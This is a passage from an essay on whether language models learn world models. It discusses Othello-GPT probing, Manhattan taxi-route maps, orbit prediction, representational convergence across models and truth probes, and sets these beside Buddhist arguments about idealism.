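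To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. That removed a quarter of the possible games, yet only 0.02 per cent of the copy's top predictions on ordinary games were illegal. Yetman argues that the network cannot be looking up moves in a table, because the table would have no entries for the missing games.

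The researchers then looked for a board inside the network by training probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about more than a fifth of the squares. The best non-linear probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network, so its accuracy depended on what the network had learned.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler description of how the model represents the board. They trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy. Linear probes for colour had failed because a disc that stays black is "mine" at one turn and "yours" at the next, so the same weighted sum picks out black discs at one turn and white discs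 at the next.

Both teams then edited the board. They took a partly played game, chose one square and changed the activations so that the probe reported something different there. Nanda and colleagues did this by simple addition:

*x*′ = *x* + α*d*,

where *x* is the activation, *d* is the probe's direction for, say, "mine", and α sets the size of the change. They made the change at every layer. An edit to a single layer is unlikely to work, because later layers bring back information about the old board from earlier positions in the list.

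If the edited board allowed ten legal moves, the researchers compared them with the network's ten most likely moves. They counted as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. Without an edit, the network averaged 2.68 errors against the edited board. The edits by Li and colleagues reduced this to 0.12, and the additions by Nanda and colleagues reduced a similar starting figure to 0.10.

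Some of the edits produced boards that no sequence of legal moves can reach, but the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the experiment's most impressive result, because no game record could have taught the network which moves are legal on an impossible board. The move list in the input stayed the same throughout, and when it implied different legal moves from the edited board, the network's predictions matched the board. The board state is therefore causal in the sense Li, Viégas and Wattenberg defined.

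Later work suggests that the finding is not limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Mistral, on the game and report that all seven learned the board's layout.

### A board that the moves determine

None of this shows that the network represents anything beyond its text. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the moves and the fixed rules of Othello together determine a unique board at every turn, and that a short program can compute it. So in ordinary play, nothing distinguishes a state that tracks the board from one that summarises the moves. The word "Cairo", by contrast, does not determine a latitude in this way.

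A physical Othello board can differ from the record of the game. Suppose a player's sleeve turns over a disc after the twentieth move and nobody notices. The legal moves on the table change, but the list of moves played does not, and neither does the network's state. That state still matches the recorded game but is now wrong about the table. The "world" in this experiment is a mathematical object that the text determines. Othello is therefore useful for studying how a network computes something hidden, but poorly suited to finding out what the resulting state is about.

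Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, changed the rules of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two discs of a trapped line. The same list of moves can then be legal in both games but lead to different boards, so the list alone no longer determines the board. They trained networks on mixtures of two games. Probes fitted to one game could edit the other game's board nearly as well as that game's own probes, so the networks did not keep an entirely separate board for each game. They also found a mechanism in the middle layers that affected which rules the network applied to an ambiguous list, and they could switch the rules by editing it.

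In another experiment, Chawla and colleagues kept the rules the same but gave the squares a second, scrambled set of names. The network's activations for the two sets of names had almost the same arrangement, apart from a rotation. They estimated a single rotation from some games and applied it to activations from others. At nearly every layer, the network could then continue a game recorded in the ordinary names as if it had read the scrambled ones. The network's representation of the board therefore does not depend on particular words, though it could still depend on the relations between words, since renaming the squares left those relations intact.

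### Many local rules

Othello-GPT has only eight layers and processes the moves in parallel, so it cannot update the board one move at a time, as a person would, for a game of up to sixty moves. It relies heavily on local rules instead. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that responds when the opponent has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The neuron pushes the network's state for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is a rule of thumb, because whether A4 traps anything also depends on the colours of the discs, and the rest of the network has to correct the mistakes.

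Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. They tried to predict each neuron's output with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether E2 is empty. In layer 5 this worked well for 913 of 2,048 neurons (*R*² above 0.7). The network stayed accurate when they replaced the outputs of such neurons with the trees' predictions, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

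They then tested the neurons for one pattern at a time. A move can be legal because it traps discs along a diagonal, a row, or both. They switched off the neurons for one such pattern and measured the move's probability. Outside the central area of the board, the probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions that depended on the pattern, compared with 0.8 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons do what their rules describe, but the move usually kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

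One of these may be a shortcut that does not need the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. This happens more often towards the end, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the board still changes the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use both methods. Its predictions are also less reliable at this stage. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves, rather than checking only its top choice, and found that this total rises during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58.

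A network that relies on so many local rules still has a model of the board by the definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed, because the definition concerns what the state matches and not how the network computes it. How the network computes the state does affect where the match will fail. A rule about A4, B4 and C4 does not cover the same pattern one row down, so the network needs a separate rule for that row. A network trained on games with too little variety may lack some of these rules and still predict familiar games well.

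### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network's predictions were consistent with a single map. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained some networks on shortest routes, some on "noisy" routes that were shortest after they varied the street lengths to imitate traffic, and some on random walks.

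The networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was one the streets allow, and a linear probe could usually identify the current intersection. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places.

Legal next moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the board. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for a thousand. A program that chooses columns at random keeps no track of the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are rarely full. Two positions can also allow the same next moves and differ only in which moves they allow much later.

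So the researchers tested longer continuations. They took two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The driver has the same options after either route, so a network with a street map should accept the same continuations after both. They also took routes that reach different places and checked whether the network accepted the continuations that distinguish them. Shalizi and Crutchfield's causal states follow the same principle.

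Finally, the researchers introduced detours. With a fixed probability at each turn, they replaced the network's choice with another legal direction, and the network had to continue from there.

| Training routes | Valid next turn | Probe finds intersection | Same place, same continuations | Valid routes, 10% chance of detour at each turn | Valid routes, 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% | 0% |
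| Noisy shortest | 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 74% |

The random-walk network shows that a probe can decode a network's location even when the network behaves inconsistently there. The probe found the right intersection 99 per cent of the time, but in half of the tests the network accepted different continuations depending on how it had reached the same intersection. When the researchers drew the street map that its routes implied, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional slips could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

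The same-place test is strict, because a pair of routes fails if the network accepts even one continuation after one route but rejects it after the other. Detours better show whether such failures matter. A 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn reduced the share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent for the network trained on shortest routes. The random-walk network, despite its strange map, coped well until most turns were detours. This is probably because shortest routes never show what to do after a wrong turn, whereas random walks are full of turns that lead nowhere in particular. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the noisy-route network was as large as the random-walk network but did as badly as the much smaller shortest-route network.

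The two versions of Othello-GPT differed in a similar way. The version trained on random games treated openings that led to the same board as equivalent, and it still played almost perfectly when the researchers changed some of the moves. The championship version usually treated such openings as different, and it failed when the researchers changed any moves. It was trained on far fewer games, and those games were played to win. Either difference could be the cause. Vafa and colleagues found the same inconsistency in language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle they set, but it passed only 21 per cent of the tests of whether it treated two sets of clues as equivalent when both left the same arrangements possible.

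Changing the training method can make a network's map more coherent. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several steps ahead instead of one. On small street networks, they measured how similar the internal states were for different routes with the same destination and next position. Predicting four steps ahead raised the similarity from 0.22 to 0.32, but it also encouraged a new mistake, linking places merely because they later led to the same place. The researchers reduced this mistake by also training each forecast to match the internal state the network reached further along the route, which raised the similarity to 0.38. They report that the method also made networks trained on the Manhattan routes more robust. An incoherent map therefore seems to result from particular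 data and training rather than from prediction as such.

### Planetary orbits

A street map records where things are, whereas a law of motion explains how they move. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits had learned Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the positions of planets in new ones almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.9999). According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

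*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*².

The researchers gave the network some further training in which the correct output was this force. If it already used forces to predict orbits, a small number of examples should have been enough. It produced poor forces. They then used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's answers, and got a different one for each sample of solar systems, including

*F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁).

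The same search did recover Newton's law from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues tried a similar method on Othello. They trained networks on many small, invented tasks whose answers depended only on the board, and checked which boards the networks treated alike. The networks tended to treat boards alike when they had the same legal next moves. When they trained one network to output the whole board, it often gave a wrong board with the same legal next moves as the true one. One would expect this if a network keeps mainly what helps it predict the next word of the text, though an ideal predictor would also keep whatever affects later moves.

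The orbit result shows that the network did not apply Newton's law, but it may have had some other model of the orbits. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses long before Newton explained them by forces, and fitting an ellipse to a planet's past positions predicts its later ones very accurately. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that a network can learn either kind of model, depending on three choices in its training.

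One choice is how to write the coordinates. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and had to learn during training which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. It learned the order of the positions only roughly, and it needed an accurate distance to the sun to compute the force correctly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. Small errors then built up until planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity, so they also added noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from errors.

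The remaining choice was how many earlier positions the network could use. When it could use a hundred, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.998) and the forces less well (0.9). When it could use only two, probes recovered the forces almost perfectly (0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less well (0.9). The network that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions.

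This is good evidence that the earlier failure depended on the training, but weaker evidence that the network limited to two positions discovered Newton's mechanics. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more. One can also estimate the planet's acceleration from three successive positions:

acceleration ≈ (next − 2 × current + previous) / (time step)².

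The network receives the planet's previous and current positions and outputs the next one. If the prediction is right, simple arithmetic on these three positions gives the force, so finding the force inside the network is less surprising than it looks. The experiment was also simpler, with one planet and a fixed sun, and it used probes. Nobody has shown in this setting that the network could apply the force to a new task, the test the original network failed.

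### Effects inside a dream

Dharmakīrti held that what is ultimately real is what can produce effects (*arthakriyā*). A particular fire is ultimately real because it burns and cooks, but the general concept of fire is not, because it has no such effects. By this criterion, Othello-GPT's board state is real, because changing it changes the model's next move.

But *arthakriyā* can mean either having an effect or accomplishing a purpose. Dharmakīrti uses the second meaning when he explains which cognitions are trustworthy. When a cold person sees a fire on a hillside and walks to it, the cognition is trustworthy if the fire warms them.

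The editing experiments show only that a state has effects. A dreamed tiger can make the dreamer run, and if it turned into a kitten, the dreamer would probably stop. Vasubandhu's reply about dreams allows for such effects. An edit to Othello-GPT shows that one event inside the network depends on another, but not that anything outside the network corresponds to the board.

In Dharmakīrti's best-known example, two people each see a gleam of light, take it for a jewel and run towards it. One gleam comes from a jewel and the other from a lamp. Both people are mistaken, because a gleam is not a jewel, but only the one who saw the jewel's gleam comes back with a jewel. Accomplishing a purpose shows that a cognition is reliably connected with the thing one wants, even if its content is wrong.

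The taxi network trained on shortest routes is like the person who finds the jewel. Its routes derive from real streets and usually reach the destination, although its predictions do not fit any correct map. A few detours are enough to make the routes fail. Success is stronger evidence of an accurate model when the goals and circumstances vary.

### What success at varied goals requires

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem about this. It concerns an agent that receives goals and chooses actions to achieve them, and it makes these assumptions:

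- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The chance of moving from one state to another depends only on the current state and the action, and it does not change over time.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- For a wide range of goals with several steps, the agent's chance of success is close to the best possible.

Under these assumptions, one can use the agent's choices alone to work out approximately how the environment responds to each action. The guaranteed accuracy is higher for agents that can handle longer goals and fail less often.

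In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability *p*, after which the door closes again. The agent can aim for the door to open at most *k* times in ten presses, or more than *k* times, and must commit to one goal by first stepping left or right. If *p* is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. A perfect agent will therefore choose "more than *k*" when *k* is six and "at most *k*" when *k* is seven. Someone who sees it switch can infer that *p* is about 0.7. With a hundred presses, the switch would determine *p* to within about 0.01.

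Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices need not reveal how likely each outcome is if the agent succeeds only at goals that are one step long. An agent choosing the better of two buttons, for example, needs to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely.

The theorem's proof uses the agent's choices and assumes nothing about its internal workings. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. So although the theorem is sometimes summarised as showing that capable agents contain world models, it doesn't guarantee that a probe would find a map in an agent's activations.

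The theorem also doesn't apply to a network that only predicts text, or to an agent that is good at only a few familiar tasks. The taxi networks' only kind of goal was to reach a single destination, and most of them failed once they left their usual routes, so their poor maps are consistent with the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, which is unrealistic for a city because a driver can't see which streets are closed ahead.

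Vasubandhu could accept the theorem too, because it treats an environment as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and a sufficiently regular dream would fit that description. If a dreamer could achieve any goal within the dream, an observer could work out the dream's regularities from the dreamer's choices. Two environments made of different things but with the same probabilities would also yield the same model. Dharmakīrti saw no conflict between treating efficacy as the mark of the real and arguing for idealism.

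Successful action is more useful against the narrower claim that a language model's states match only its text. A prediction in the Othello experiments can be checked against the rules and the move list alone, whereas a model's directions to an address in Cairo have to work on the actual streets. Vasubandhu can redescribe a person's arrival as one more experience in the same stream of mind, but a car that follows the directions arrives outside the model, where other people can see it. For well-known routes, the text may describe the streets so well that a state matching the text is enough to get the car there. That explanation becomes less plausible if the model also reaches new addresses and finds its way around closures that no text has mentioned, because it then has to combine what it learned in ways that fit the streets themselves.

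## Why separately trained models agree

The realist also demanded an explanation of why everyone present sees the same village. Separately trained models agree in a similar way. Networks that differ in design, training data and purpose tend to treat the same things as alike, even when one learned from text and another from pictures. This agreement alone doesn't establish that they all learned about the same world, because it is possible to agree about something that isn't there, as Vasubandhu's hungry ghosts do when they all see a river of pus.

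### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same events, and Huh and colleagues think networks trained on either will come to represent the events themselves as they improve.

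Nobody can compare two networks' activations number by number, because the hundredth entry in one has nothing to do with the hundredth entry in the other. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to a vision network and their captions to a language model, and listed the ten items whose activations were most similar to each item's in each network. The score is

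average over all items of (neighbours that appear on both lists) / 10.

Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance, and two that agreed completely would score 1. Better language models agreed more closely with vision networks, but the highest score was only 0.16, which means the two networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

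They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Suppose that every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. Pictures of rain and of umbrellas then occur together exactly as often as sentences about them do:

P(picture *a*, picture *b*) = P(event *a*, event *b*) = P(sentence *a*, sentence *b*).

One common training method teaches a network to tell observations that occurred close together from those that did not. In the best solution, the dot product of two observations' vectors equals, apart from a constant, the measure of association behind static word vectors. The picture network and the sentence network would therefore end up with the same similarities.

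Real pictures and sentences do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues mention that language may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". They accept that models may agree only on the information that pictures and text share.

Even in the idealised world, the networks would converge only on which events occur together, and that pattern doesn't identify the events. For example, networks trained on the weather newspaper and the market newspaper would agree perfectly. Huh and colleagues allow in a footnote that the pattern might be the "platonic reality". *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a philosophical critique from 2026, suggests the more modest reading that models converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. It adds that the hypothesis still needs a criterion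 for what determines a representation's content.

### How closely the models agree

Some of the early evidence for convergence was a statistical side effect. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated networks score higher on measures comparing whole arrangements when their vectors are long and the items are few. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely. Larger models can therefore seem more alike even when they are not.

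To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture and recomputed the best match many times. They set a threshold that shuffled data would rarely exceed, and rescaled the real score:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if the score is below the threshold.

If the real score is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.25, for example, the corrected score is 0.2. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, a widely used measure of the whole arrangement, CKA, rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86 before the correction. After it, the correlation was 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. So better models agree more about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are.

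This agreement extends beyond close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) computes the shortest set of links that joins all the items in each model. More capable models had more of these links in common, but the trend faded as the comparison required the links' lengths to match more exactly. The models are like two diagrams of the same underground railway that connect the stations in the same way but space them differently.

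A sample of 1,024 pictures is too small to test for detailed agreement. For both networks, the nearest item to a photograph of a car may be some other vehicle, because the sample contains nothing closer. In a sample of millions, the nearest item may be a car in the same pose for the vision network, but a caption about the same model of car for the language model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the sample to 15 million, and the score for one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger samples, so sample size alone does not explain the fall.

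A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, since two models would very rarely share even one of their ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million by luck. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of the sample instead of the nearest ten items, agreement did not fall as the sample grew. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange things differently within them. Longer captions raised agreement at first, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words, so short captions do not fully explain the low agreement. They also found that recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests agreed with vision networks less closely than the earlier trend predicted.

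Language models agree with one another much more closely. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that turn a passage of text into a single vector. The researchers trained a program to translate one model's vectors into another's without giving it the same passage encoded by both models. The program had to make the translated vectors look like the second model's own, preserve the distances between them, and recover the originals when it translated back. When matching a passage with one of 8,192 candidates, it was correct 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of models.

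The method did much worse with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions together. When it translated into CLIP's vectors, it chose correctly in at most 35 per cent of cases, and in 1 per cent or fewer for two of the five text models, even though the passages were still text. As Jha and colleagues say, their results are strong evidence for a version of the hypothesis restricted to text. But someone who thinks models' states are about text would also expect models trained on text to agree.

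### Text compared with the senses

Colour is the best-known case in which a text-only model matches human perception. People judge orange to be closer to red than to blue. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) found that the distances between language models' states for colour words closely follow such judgements, especially in larger models. Huh and colleagues repeated the comparison and also counted how often colours occur together in small photographs. These counts, which used no words, gave roughly the same arrangement of colours.

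That is fairly good evidence that text and pictures get their colour structure from a common source, because pixel counts contain no descriptions. However, people chose what to photograph, and they tend to photograph the kinds of things they also write about.

Text-only models do less well on other aspects of the senses. Psychologists ask people to rate words, for example on how pleasant a thing is or how strongly one experiences it through smell. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared such ratings with those of language models. Emotion and salience seemed to be learnable from language alone, but the models' knowledge of sensation and movement was poor. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) describes similar 2025 results from two large collections of human ratings, the Glasgow and Lancaster norms. The models' ratings agreed strongly with people's on features unrelated to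 the senses or movement, but less well on sensory and motor features.

*The Grounding Gap* also repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept. The 21 language models it tested differed consistently from people in how they connected abstract concepts to experience, although two of the models contained internal features related to sensation, inner states and social life. These comparisons show that convergence has limits, but they don't explain why it happens. On either explanation, a text-only model can learn about smells only what people have written about them.

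### A common world or common data

According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers have not agreed on what the models are converging to. One explanation is that a common world shaped all the data. Another is that the models learned from the same texts, or from texts that follow the same habits of description. Writers everywhere sort animals into dogs and cats, for instance, and mention a city's country more often than its soil. The second explanation has the same form as the Yogācāra claim that people see the same river because they carry similar seeds.

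The explanations can both be true, since texts about Cairo agree with one another largely because of Cairo. But agreement between models is evidence of a common world only to the extent that common data would not have produced it anyway. If *A* is the finding that two models agree, its weight as evidence depends on the ratio

P(*A* | a common world) / P(*A* | common data alone).

If two models are trained on the same web pages, both probabilities are high, so their ratio is close to 1. Two models trained on *The Lord of the Rings* would agree about where Mordor is. Researchers can control what two networks learn from, whereas a believer in seeds can't check which seeds two people carry.

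In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training examples that two small networks had in common. The networks were generally more alike when they shared more examples. The researchers also gave two networks identical pictures of coloured shapes and digits but different labels, such as the shape for one and the digit for the other. The more the labels overlapped, the more alike the networks became. So common data and common tasks each contribute to the similarity, at least in small networks of the same design.

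Network design can also make models similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA score of 0.864 for untrained language models and 0.612 for trained ones, and attributes the remaining similarity to shared design and shared statistics of language. The comparison is a good reason not to read too much into a high score. But it doesn't show that trained models are alike for the same reasons as untrained ones, and Gröger and colleagues found that CKA scores are inflated.

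A clean test of whether large language models agree because of a shared world or shared data would require training them on texts from separate sources. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) notes that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on overlapping collections of web pages, books and Wikipedia. It says that complete independence is unattainable at this scale, and that it is an open question how to separate the effects of shared data from those of a shared world.

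Park (2026) ran a small version of this test in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, using the coordinates of 5,075 real cities to generate answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities or whether two lines between cities cross. The networks received the answers and code names for the cities, but never the coordinates. Networks trained on a single kind of question often arranged the cities quite differently from one another. Networks trained on two or three kinds arranged them much more similarly, with a CKA similarity score of about 0.85 in most of the layers tested, even when they shared no kind of question.

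This is the clearest evidence that a common world can make models agree without common training examples. It also supports a suggestion by Huh and colleagues that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. But the networks had the same design and used the same code names. Park's questions were also exact and entirely about geometry, whereas people write about cities for many reasons. The networks trained on one kind of question also show that a common world is not enough by itself to make models agree.

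*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of chemical symbols and others as the positions of its atoms, yet the two kinds agreed more closely with each other than vision and language models had. Models that predicted a material's energy more accurately were more similar to the best model.

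However, training data influenced the models' states more than their design did. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave the models structures very unlike their training data, nearly all produced states that contained little information. By some measures this made the models look more alike, so models can agree because they fail in the same way.

Telescope data come closer to what the test needs, because a sky survey records whatever is in its field of view without anyone having to describe it. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) compared networks' states for the same galaxies, shown in images from different telescopes and in spectra, which record how much light arrives at each wavelength. Networks whose states gave better estimates of a galaxy's mass, distance and rate of star formation also agreed more about which galaxies had the most similar states. Human habits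 of description are unlikely to explain this pattern.

Agreement about neighbours does not guarantee that a probe will work on images from a new source. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) made 139 comparisons with 36 networks and found agreement above chance in all of them. They then trained probes to estimate redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that astronomers use to judge its distance. The probes worked on new images from the same survey, with an average *R*² of 0.50, but on images from another survey, every one did worse than guessing the average. Similarly, turning a map upside down keeps each town's neighbours the same, but the rule "north is up" no longer works. They also found that larger networks did not agree more closely once they had allowed for differences in design, which counts against the idea that size drives convergence.

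Neither astronomy experiment fully separates the two explanations. In Duraphe and colleagues' comparisons between images, the same network processed both telescopes' pictures, so the agreement may come partly from the network. Most of the networks in both experiments had learned from everyday photographs, which people took and selected. The cleanest test is Borrell and colleagues' comparison of image networks with Specformer, a network for spectra that had never processed an everyday photograph. They list its training as "contrastive", which often means learning to match pairs. If those pairs matched spectra with images of the same galaxies, the two sides of the comparison had not learned separately.

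## Cases where the text and the world disagree

Dharmakīrti argued that the colour blue and the awareness of blue are not different, because nobody ever finds one without the other. He compared them to the two moons that a person with an eye disease sees, which always appear together and are really one moon. As Finnigan explains, a realist who wants to show that the two are distinct needs a case in which someone perceives them separately, and there is none.

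The Hindu philosopher Śaṅkara thought he had one. When we look at a pot and then at a cloth, the object changes but awareness continues. Taber (2020), in *Philosophical Reflections on the sahopalambhaniyama Argument*, replies on Dharmakīrti's behalf that the awareness of the pot in particular has gone, along with the pot. He sets out the argument like this:

1. Two things that we invariably apprehend together are not different.
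2. We invariably apprehend an object together with the cognition of it.
3. Therefore an object and the cognition of it are not different.

Dharmakīrti says that this conclusion holds even if there is an external object. Taber takes him to be arguing against people who think we see external things directly. A Sautrāntika, who thinks we only infer them, could accept the argument.

Śubhagupta, a Buddhist realist, attacked the first premise. Hattori, in *Bāhyārthasiddhikārikā of Subhagupta*, dates him to about 650 to 750. His objections also survive in an eighth-century work by Śāntarakṣita and its commentary by Kamalaśīla, which Jha (1937) translates in *The Tattvasangraha*. Śubhagupta pointed out that people say "together" only of two things. Buddhists also held that the mind and its accompanying mental factors occur together but are different. In his account, blue and the cognition of blue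 always occur together because the same earlier conditions produce both.

Kamalaśīla replied that two things are guaranteed to occur together only if they are identical or causally linked, and that things which arise at the same moment cannot cause each other. He held that common conditions are not enough, because they would make the eye an object of the cognition too. That is a good reason to doubt that a common origin explains what a cognition is about, but a common origin can still explain why two different things always occur together. For example, separate copies of a newspaper all carry the same headline because one press printed them.

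Only the form of this argument carries over to language models. Dharmakīrti relied on a claim about consciousness, that awareness of an object includes awareness of itself, and the comparison assumes nothing like that about a model. What carries over is a problem about evidence. The latitude of Cairo and the latitude that texts give for Cairo are different things, but they are the same number, so a probe that recovers one recovers the other. Let *w*(*x*) be the fact about an item *x*, and *t*(*x*) what the text says about it. If

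*w*(*x*) = *t*(*x*) for every item in the test,

the probe makes exactly the same errors measured against the world as against the text. Only items for which the two differ can show which of them a state follows.

Some tests include no cases where the text and the world disagree. Researchers trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chat model's activations, and the best were 94 to 98 per cent accurate. Language models had written the conversations by playing users with assigned attributes, so there was no real user whose age could have differed from what the text suggested. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences of the same conversations, without using a language model, and it was 92 to 98 per cent accurate. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out that the model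 represents its users.

### True statements and probable ones

A sentence can be true of the world but improbable as text, because its probability depends on what people write. Truth and probability usually match, as with "Cairo is in Egypt", which is both true and common. They often don't match when a sentence contains "not". For example, "Cairo is not in Peru" is true, but hardly anyone has a reason to write it.

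Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used the difference between true and probable text in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They gave Llama-2 models short statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger, along with negated versions of some of them. In some of the negated sets, the true statements were less probable than the false ones. Marks and Tegmark made a probe by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. For comparison, they trained another probe on unrelated text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. That probe separated true statements from false ones poorly, so the probability of the wording does not explain how the models' activations separate them.

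A truth probe could still exploit other features of the wording. Garg trained the simple classifier on the same statements to measure how well wording alone predicts whether they are true. It was 97 to 99 per cent accurate on the number comparisons and close to chance on the cities. A better test is to train a probe on one kind of statement and use it on another, because wording clues from the first kind are unlikely to help with the second. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with the accuracies that Marks and Tegmark published, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

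| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | Llama-2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Spanish words | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, plain and negated | Spanish words, negated | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities, plain only | Cities, negated | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

Garg measures how much of the room above the wording score a probe fills:

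(probe − wording) / (1 − wording).

For the probe that went from numbers to Spanish words, this is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.94. This is strong evidence that the models represent something that true statements on unrelated subjects have in common. The result for negated Spanish words is even stronger evidence, because a probe that followed probability would have scored below 50 per cent on them.

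Some probes were trained only on affirmative statements about cities, which are true exactly when they pair a city with its own country. Such a probe may learn to detect the pairing instead of the truth. The negated statement "Cairo is not in Egypt" contains the right pairing but is false. On the larger model, the probe got most of the negated statements wrong.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. These were small neural networks trained on true and false statements, and they failed on negated versions of those statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that the failure can be complete and depends on the layer. It measures a probe by AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked true statement scores higher than a randomly picked false one. From layer 4 onward,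 probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on similar facts. On negated facts, their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, so they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. In the middle layers, probes trained on the simple facts also worked well on the negated ones. Perhaps the early layers represent only that, for example, Cairo and Egypt go together, and later layers combine this with the "not".

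Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed a formula in 2024 that explains how a probe can get things backwards. They describe the activation for a statement as roughly

*a* = *μ* + *τ* *t*_G + *τ* *p* *t*_P,

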